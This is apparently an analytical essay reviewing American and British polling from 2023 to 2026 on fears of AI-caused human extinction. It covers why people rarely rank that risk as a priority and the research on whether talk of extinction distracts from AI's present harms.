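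The presence of two AI fears in the 2026 top ten may reflect new survey questions as much as new fears. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) listed only one fear under AI, that it would replace people at work, which 49.2 percent of Americans shared. That fear remained outside the top ten in 2026, below climate change. Neither of the two AI fears in the top ten is about extinction. World war, which could plausibly lead to extinction, also rose, from a tie for fifth place in 2025 to second in 2026.

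*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (Tangermann, 2026) bases its headline on the same survey. The survey's ranking supports the headline for fear of AI's effect on politics and the economy, but the article also quotes Ashley Kranjac, a Chapman sociologist, who warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

Several pollsters have asked about AI and human survival without mentioning other threats. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News survey that YouGov ran in October 2025. Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی ہے* (2026) covers a poll that Politico published in September 2026, shortly before Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table lists these results alongside the answers about AI from the two American surveys of April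 2023.

| Date | Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, same survey | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 citizens | AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity, with no time limit | 44% |
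| October 2025 | Yahoo News and YouGov, 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| September 2026 | Politico, 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac, national poll of adults | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Differences between the surveys account for part of the rise from 9 to 73 percent, since the three lowest figures all date from April 2023 and already span 35 points. The statements also become easier to agree with further down the table. Someone can think AI "could potentially threaten" survival without thinking it is likely to kill everyone. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll of registered voters in which just 27 percent called extinction from AI likely.

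Answers to questions that pollsters repeated, or asked in similar words, suggest a smaller change. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in its March poll. In October 2026, 64 percent told the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported nearly the same share, 63 percent, in February. YouGov, however, judged in September that concern was rising quickly. The warnings that month may well have increased the fear of extinction in particular, but none of these polls asked an identical question about it before and after them.

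The people most afraid of AI may also have changed. In 2023, 63 percent of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In 2026, Chapman found that heavy users worried less about AI than others did, though it asked about different harms. Differences by age have been more consistent. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about extinction by AI in 2023, and nearly twice as likely to choose AI from YouGov's list in August 2025.

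Questions about one threat at a time also give a confusing picture of the other risks. In a late 2025 survey of 1,148 American citizens, YouGov found that 46 percent thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. In its December 2025 survey of 1,126 citizens, a quarter thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction. Comparing that result with the Yahoo News result makes AI look twice as frightening as climate change, but when people chose from one list a few weeks earlier, climate change got almost three times as many votes as AI. These single-threat polls can't be combined into a ranking, because "destroy humanity" is a looser phrase than "cause the extinction of the human race", and a nuclear war need not cause extinction.

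### How the public's order differs from the experts'

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction by 2100, with nuclear war well behind. The public puts nuclear war first. The disagreement may be partly because people understand "extinction" differently. The superforecasters also put nuclear war first when asked what was most likely to kill a tenth of humanity, and people who answer a poll in a few seconds may well have a disaster of that scale in mind.

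The public's disagreement with Ord and Halstead over climate change is harder to dismiss. Climate change ranks second in YouGov's lists and first in the British open answers. Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change was a hundredth of his estimate for AI, and Halstead's estimate for climate change was far lower than Ord's. Many people probably think of climate change as the worst thing happening to the planet, which is reasonable but doesn't make it the most likely cause of human extinction.

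People also choose asteroids more often than AI, whereas the superforecasters thought AI was almost 90 times as likely to cause extinction this century as asteroids, eruptions and similar hazards combined. YouGov's list sets no time limit, and a huge impact is reasonable to expect over tens of millions of years. But Rethink Priorities' British survey set a 100-year limit, and cosmic events still got almost three times as many mentions as AI. Of the AI estimates described earlier, only Fodor's 0.0005 percent is low enough to justify ranking cosmic events above AI.

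People who rank AI low among threats may still think it is dangerous. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of about 15 percent for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, although the most common answer was around 1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public found a median of 2 percent, so the 15 percent figure is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, the typical American thinks extinction from AI is several times as likely as the tournament's experts did, and ranks AI low only because other dangers seem even more likely.

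## Why do people who think AI could end humanity rarely put it first?

Americans who think AI is likely to end humanity are barely more likely than others to name it as a top political issue. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reports that 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. 25 percent of voters thought extinction was likely and didn't name AI.

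By subtraction, about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction was likely and named AI. So about 7 percent of the people who thought extinction was likely named AI, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else, a gap that could be chance. Around two-thirds of the voters who named AI did not think extinction was likely, so they presumably had some other worry about it, such as jobs.

Someone who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, may still care about it a lot, so the poll's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. But it is odd that such an alarming belief makes so little difference to their priorities.

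### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

Perhaps many of the people who call extinction likely don't firmly believe it, since their answers change easily. The public's estimates of extinction risk from AI fell sharply after the Forecasting Research Institute showed people the odds of other unlikely events. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller drop for extinction from any cause. Some American participants were given a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. They put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people who had no lesson.

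Politics seems to affect the answers too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Both groups saw the same three years of AI progress, so party loyalty or news sources probably explain part of the split.

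Weak belief is therefore part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because people who do take extinction seriously still tend to put other things first.

### Likely, but not likely enough

In July 2022, Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans how likely human extinction was in the next 100 years, and how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. The median answers were 5 percent and 30 percent. Seventy-one percent of participants put the risk below their own threshold. A survey of 143 people in China gave medians of 15 and 40 percent.

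This is a coherent reason for an ordinary person to put extinction second. But it doesn't fit the quarter of voters in The Argument's poll who called extinction "likely", since they presumably put its probability above 30 percent.

Some participants were inconsistent too. In the same American survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general", but 71 percent gave figures implying that it should not be. At least a third of participants must therefore have given both answers.

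People can easily agree with a statement like that when they don't have to weigh it against anything else. In March 2024, another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But people disagreed about extinction more than about any other issue. Their rankings of it were more spread out than if everyone had chosen a position at random, so a sizeable group must have put it near the top while a larger one put it near the bottom.

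Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when they had to choose between spending on preventing extinction and on five everyday issues, their answers barely differed from the other group's. The lesson on probability, which 568 people either took or skipped, didn't change priorities either.

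Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, whatever they believe about the odds. They also concede that they did not look closely at whether people feel a stronger duty to those who are suffering now. This explanation seems at least as plausible, since a person who feels that duty could accept every estimate of the risk and still put health care first.

### Prices, health care and the war in Iran

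The explanation with the most evidence is that people put daily concerns ahead of it. A few days after The Argument's poll, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy came first, at 32 percent. In the same month, 36 percent of Americans named an economic problem when Gallup (2026) asked about the country's most important problem.

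The public warnings from AI researchers in September 2026 don't appear to have changed this. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found in late October that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that the importance of inflation reached a record high that month. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy as the top issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy.

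Someone who fears extinction might sensibly vote on other issues, because an issue matters to the choice between candidates only if they differ on it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A voter who sees no difference on AI policy may as well choose on health care. Saying that people have more pressing concerns partly restates the puzzle, since few things sound more pressing than the death of everyone.

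### Everyone or almost everyone

Another explanation is that people don't feel how much worse extinction would be than other disasters. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population
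- a catastrophe that immediately kills 100 percent

Most people ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity as worse, and one that kills 100 percent as worst. Those who did then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, or the one between 80 and 100 percent dead. Choosing the second means treating extinction as uniquely bad, since only extinction ends humanity's future.

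Other participants saw changed versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a short reminder that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future. A fourth described that future as a utopia without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

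| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people. Among the public, all the differences from the basic version were larger than chance would easily produce, except for sterility in the United States.

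The usual answer makes sense if you count deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and often fail to consider the long term. The zebra and sterility versions support the claim about immediate victims, because people gave extinction more weight when the catastrophe killed fewer humans. The reminder supports the claim about the long term, though it also told participants fairly plainly what to consider.

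These results help explain why the public doesn't give AI extra weight for being more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone. They don't explain The Argument's poll, because someone who ignores future generations but thinks AI will probably kill 8 billion people still has an overwhelming reason to put it first.

Insensitivity to scale, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims, may explain more. A 0.0125 percent chance of losing 8 billion people carries the same expected deaths as the certain loss of a city of one million. Yet in Coleman and colleagues' city experiment, even people who had just thought about such a city required a 9.5 percent chance of extinction, 760 times as high, before they would put it first. Expected deaths aren't the only reasonable guide to priorities, but a guide would have to be very different to justify that figure.

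### Harm that people can picture

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A danger without precedent therefore seems less likely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear war, which the television film *The Day After* showed to American viewers in 1983. Those viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. People know AI takeover only from films such as *The Terminator*, which make it easy to imagine but also make it look like fantasy.

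Online searches fit this account. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the widely reported statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and that such data don't predict lasting political pressure.

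Jain similarly argues that AI's dangers stay theoretical until voters see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can change fast once they do. He compares AI to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did so in 2022, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until after the ruling. The comparison is discouraging for extinction, since voters can't experience it and then respond, but a smaller disaster caused by AI might change their opinion.

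But people don't make AI a priority just because its effects feel close. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 percent of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Yet only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. Some voters probably counted lost jobs as an economic problem, in which case polls of top issues understate how much AI worries people.

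### Who could do something about it?

Most people think the risk of extinction can be reduced, but they doubt that they can do much about it themselves. In Coleman and colleagues' first survey, 92 percent said that humanity could take actions to reduce the risk at least slightly. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated governments' ability to reduce the risk meaningfully at 5.8, companies' at 4.9, and a typical citizen's at 3.0.

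Most of the evidence is against the idea that they leave the problem to governments and companies because they trust them to handle it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that Americans have become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which suggests that they don't want to rely on the companies alone.

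However, Coleman and colleagues' participants guessed that the world spends 2 percent of its income, or roughly $2 trillion a year, on reducing the risk of extinction. That is far too high unless they were counting most of the world's investment in clean energy, so people may believe that a large effort is already under way. But they also thought the world should spend 11 percent.

### Jobs and children move people more than extinction

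Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to press for AI regulation, and they tested which messages might persuade people to do so. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise rate highly across the board.

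Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive themes, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test can't show that because it only compares messages with each other. The message that ranks last among six good ones might still persuade people, and the researchers would need a control group that saw no message to test this. The survey was also meant to learn what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but it measured which messages they found compelling, without requiring them to take either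 action.

With only three messages per theme, a single badly worded one can lower the average considerably. In the mental health theme, for example, one line about AI as a therapist did so poorly that removing it raised the average to neutral. A badly worded message could also have lowered the average for existential risk.

A message about jobs can outperform other messages in a comparison without leading anyone to protest. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

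Other experiments give more reason to think that talk of extinction can change minds. In Schubert and colleagues' study, a reminder a few sentences long doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. But that was a change in moral judgement, and Coleman and colleagues changed people's thresholds without changing their priorities. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no strong evidence that concern about existential risk from AI was growing. The 19-point rise among liberals by September 2026 is such evidence, though nobody has shown which messages caused it.

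### Warning people about unlikely disasters

Peter Sandman has advised companies, governments and campaigners on talking about risk for more than 40 years. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) responds to an Atlantic article claiming that a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The claim relied on a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, which a British review of climate economics had only assumed for its model. Sandman thought that even a sound statistic would have changed few minds.

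In his view, people mostly think a risk is serious because they are upset about it, and seldom become upset because they have learned that it is serious. He calls this feeling "outrage", which includes fear as well as anger. Extinction should provoke plenty of it, being catastrophic, unfamiliar and memorable. Sandman lists five things that get in the way:

- The fear may be so hard to bear that people deny it.
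- They may think that nothing will help, or that nothing *they* do will help.
- They may not feel responsible for preventing it.
- They may treat "extremely unlikely" as "impossible".
- They may dislike the proposed remedy more than they fear the danger.

The later surveys give the most support to the second explanation, particularly the part about one's own influence. They count against the fourth, since about three-quarters of Coleman and colleagues' participants put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or more. Denial is harder to test because people who can't bear to think about AI would give the same poll answers as people who aren't worried about it.

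Sandman's most surprising advice is about people torn between how awful a danger is and how unlikely it is. He compares them to someone on a seesaw, who will sit on whichever side the speaker leaves empty. To alarm them, he would say, "Even though it's really awful, look how unlikely it is", and let them object that it is still awful. He bases this advice on his experience as a consultant and cites no experiment. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 percent could honestly say this, but a campaigner who puts it at 25 percent could not. The advice is also of little use with the voters in The Argument's poll who already call extinction likely.

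Research has generally found that frightening messages work better when they come with an effective action that the audience can take. Drivers who worry about crashes can wear a seat belt, slow down or buy a safer car, but few people could say what to do about a superintelligence. Independent safety standards are one possible answer, and most Americans already support them. A good experiment to test this would give one group a warning about extinction and another group the same warning with a specific bill to support, then count how many people in each group contacted their representative.

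### How much of this is special to AI?

The same gap between belief and priority exists for nuclear war and climate change. The table compares Americans' expectations with the answers to Napolitan News Service's open question of June 2026. The expectations for nuclear war and climate change come from YouGov's surveys of late 2025.

| Danger | What people thought likely | Share | Named it as the most important political issue |
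|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Human extinction from AI | 27% | No category |
| Nuclear war | The United States getting into a nuclear war within ten years | 46% | No category |
| Climate change | Human extinction from climate change | About 25% | 1% |

Answers without their own category totaled 6 percent. Another 10 percent of people said Iran and 4 percent said war, and some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. The surveys also covered slightly different groups. Even so, it is hard to argue that voters neglect AI in particular.

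Pandemics are the most useful comparison because they lack several of the features that supposedly keep people from putting AI first. People remember COVID-19, and individuals can protect themselves by getting vaccinated or staying at home. Yet pandemics had no category in June 2026 either. Vivid memories and ways to protect oneself are apparently not enough to keep a possible catastrophe among voters' priorities once the immediate danger has passed.

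Everyday problems compete with all of these dangers for attention, people feel that one person can't do much about them, and concern doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the harm. These reasons probably explain most of the gap. AI in particular also gets less attention because no AI disaster compares with Hiroshima or COVID-19, and because people who worry about AI have several nearer harms to worry about first. A Quinnipiac University poll found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

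AI also offers benefits, and Sandman predicted in 2016 that these would make people reluctant to consider the risk of an AI takeover. Pandemics offer none, and nuclear weapons don't improve daily life, though some people think they keep the peace. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans were optimistic about AI's contribution to science and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. A warning that asks people to give up AI altogether therefore faces resistance that a warning about disease does not.

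## Does talk of extinction by AI take attention from other problems?

Reading about extinction by AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people and found no consistent drop in concern. Hardly anyone has measured whether such talk changes which stories editors run, which laws parliaments pass or which projects foundations fund, so those effects are much less clear.

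Research on climate change suggests that talk of extinction by AI could draw discussion away from other problems without making people much less worried about them. In the spring of 2020, people talked far less about climate change than they had before COVID-19, but several studies found that they worried about it almost as much.

### What extinction is supposed to crowd out

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction by AI draws attention away from other problems, usually AI's present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI systems, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". People in the industry make the argument too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said in June 2023 that spending all our time debating extinction was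 "an absurd use of our time".

The same month, the scientific journal Nature published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also thought talk of doom let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

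Richards and colleagues share the concern about present harms, but add that making extinction by AI a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They point out that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many dangers. People also copy each other in choosing what to pay attention to, so attention gathers on a few problems. They compare AI to an asteroid strike, which the world spends little on preventing because it has more pressing problems. The comparison gives their argument little support, since astronomers found most of the large asteroids on a small budget, without any obvious harm to climate policy. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on extinction should continue, but they object to giving extinction by AI the same priority as nuclear war.

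Evidence about attention to AI's present harms can't show whether climate change or nuclear war loses attention. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories a week, including 6 about AI's present harms and 20 about climate change. After a wave of warnings about extinction, it prints 5 stories about extinction and, because interest in AI has grown, 8 about present harms. If it still prints 100 stories, it has to drop 7 others to make room. If those are climate stories, the warnings have brought more attention to the present harms that concern Buolamwini and less to climate change.

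In their essay, Richards and colleagues also argue that a rule written to stop a rogue superintelligence might restrict the open release of AI models, which would make the technology less transparent and could protect monopolies. This conflict doesn't depend on limited attention, because legislators with unlimited time would still face it.

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers Nature's editorial with a principle from risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to give extinction some attention, but it doesn't show whether other problems lose attention as a result, or how much.

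### Five headlines about the end of the world

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran their three experiments in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each experiment used new participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

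Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

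The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look convincing by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
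|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
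| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven rose instead, though only one of those rises was clearly more than chance. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in May, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. That drop is the study's best evidence for distraction, but it didn't reappear in June with a larger sample.

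In June, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. The similar impact ratings are odd, since existential harms could end humanity, but they fit the finding that people's concern hardly grows with the number of victims.

Hoes seems unlikely to have wanted this result, since she announced it on social media as a comparison of current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* complains about that phrase but cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which overstates the finding. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present ones.

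Five headlines are far less exposure than years of news. Participants could also rate every risk on the list highly, whereas a legislator with time for only one AI bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, and some whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI. Those questions are closer to a real choice, but the main article reports only the ratings.

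The experiments provide even less evidence about newsrooms, because the researchers chose what participants read. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software, so readers never hear about the software. A foundation's staff could also stay just as worried about bias but fund something else. Researchers would have to study editors and foundations directly to find out whether this happens.

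### What happened after the warnings of 2023

An analysis posted on an online forum at the end of 2023 found few signs that institutions had turned away from AI's present harms after that spring's warnings about extinction. Its author worked in AI governance, leaned towards the people worried about extinction, and admitted that each piece of evidence was weak on its own.

The best evidence on this question concerns policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini, who made the distraction argument that same month, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference, among other subjects, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

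The United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, however, suggests that talk of extinction can take attention from other problems. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while democracy, human rights and fairness were all left to the fourth. The organisers said that countries could deal with present harms better at home or through existing international bodies. That division of labour is sensible if those other bodies do the work. But the summit shows that a subject can lose its place on a short agenda even when nobody has stopped caring about it.

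Google searches for well-known critics of present-day AI, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were at least as common during and after spring 2023 as before. The forum analysis also estimated how searches about existential risk affected other searches, after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

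These estimates hold only if nothing apart from general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. A television debate, for example, could lead viewers to look up both sides. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure, because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Several critics, including Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster around this time. Journalists who write about extinction often ask a sceptic for comment, so the warnings may well have made these critics better known. But someone who follows Bender for the argument about extinction may not have learned anything about biased software.

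The Ford and MacArthur foundations continued to fund groups that work on the present harms of AI, and in November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work, without saying over how many years. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of these grants before the warnings about extinction.

These indicators show whether attention to present harms rose or fell, but the important question is whether it rose less than it would have without the warnings about extinction. ChatGPT had made AI one of the biggest subjects in the news, so interest in nearly everything connected with it should have grown. If searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 20 percent, they might have risen by 40 percent had nobody mentioned extinction. The share of AI coverage devoted to present harms would be a better measure, though it could also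 fall for reasons unrelated to the warnings.

Nature's claim about investment has the same problem. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), this sort of claim needs separate evidence that investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the investment then distracted people. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that rapid development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper does acknowledge that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms.

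The forum analysis concluded that the dispute over distraction is itself a distraction, because people would stop quarrelling about attention if they agreed on how likely extinction was. That is only partly right. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent will accept some loss of attention to deepfakes that someone who puts it near zero would not. But whether talk of extinction is reducing attention to deepfakes is a question of fact, and both of them should want to know the answer.

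### The argument returns in 2026

New warnings from AI researchers and executives in September 2026 revived the argument with different examples. Critics in 2023 had talked mostly about bias and misinformation, but Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote about data centres and AI weapons. Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", whatever the executives who warn of it believe.

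Lennard found the timing of the warnings suspicious because they came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But that opposition had grown during three years in which talk of extinction was common. The talk evidently didn't prevent the opposition, though it could have slowed its growth.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI poses many real risks but thinks that constant attention to the apocalypse has made matters worse. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) says that people who work in AI have been wrong in most of their predictions. That record is a reason to doubt the warnings, but they could distract people equally whether they are true or false.

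Gebru, a computer scientist who has made the distraction argument for years, also argues that stories of extinction can hide human accountability, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026). If people picture AI as a creature with plans of its own, they may forget to ask who built it and who chose to use it, even if present harms get plenty of coverage.

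*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, describes the question as still contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented social and environmental harms. Both can be right, because the experiments concern what individuals worry about, while the argument about governance concerns what officials put on their agendas.

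The wave of September 2026 would be a good chance to test this properly. Researchers could count parliamentary hearings and newspaper stories about AI in the months before and after it, and see whether the share about jobs, surveillance or bias fell.

### Do people run out of worry?

The distraction argument draws on an older hypothesis from psychology, the finite pool of worry. It holds that people can worry only so much, so when one concern grows, another should shrink. *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* credits the Princeton psychologist Elke Weber with coining the phrase in 2006. Studies by Weber and by Lorraine Whitmarsh later suggested that the 2008 recession had displaced concern about the climate, and that some people had started to doubt the problem was real or serious.

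The economist Anthony Downs had offered a different explanation in 1972, which he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages.

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that they can solve it.
3. They find out how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest fades as people become discouraged or bored, often while another issue is reaching its own stage of alarm.
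5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but institutions founded during the excitement may survive.

In Downs's account, a new issue helps push out an old one that was already fading. If newspapers had lost interest in biased algorithms after 2023, talk of extinction wouldn't necessarily have been the cause. Interest in extinction by AI has so far followed a similar course. Searches for it surged in the spring of 2023 and then fell, the institute that Britain founded that year remained after interest declined, and the warnings of 2026 revived the subject. But Downs's stages are loose enough to fit the history of almost any issue, so this is a weak test of his account.

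COVID-19 was a better test. It arrived suddenly, for reasons unconnected with climate policy, and dominated nearly everyone's life for months. If people can only worry about so much at once, their worry about the climate should have dropped.

In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 people in the UK in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Fifty-five percent chose climate change as the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

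People did talk less about climate change during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020, a drop of more than half. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger fall on Facebook in the United States, where people shared 80 percent fewer links about climate change as the virus spread that spring. Sharing recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires.

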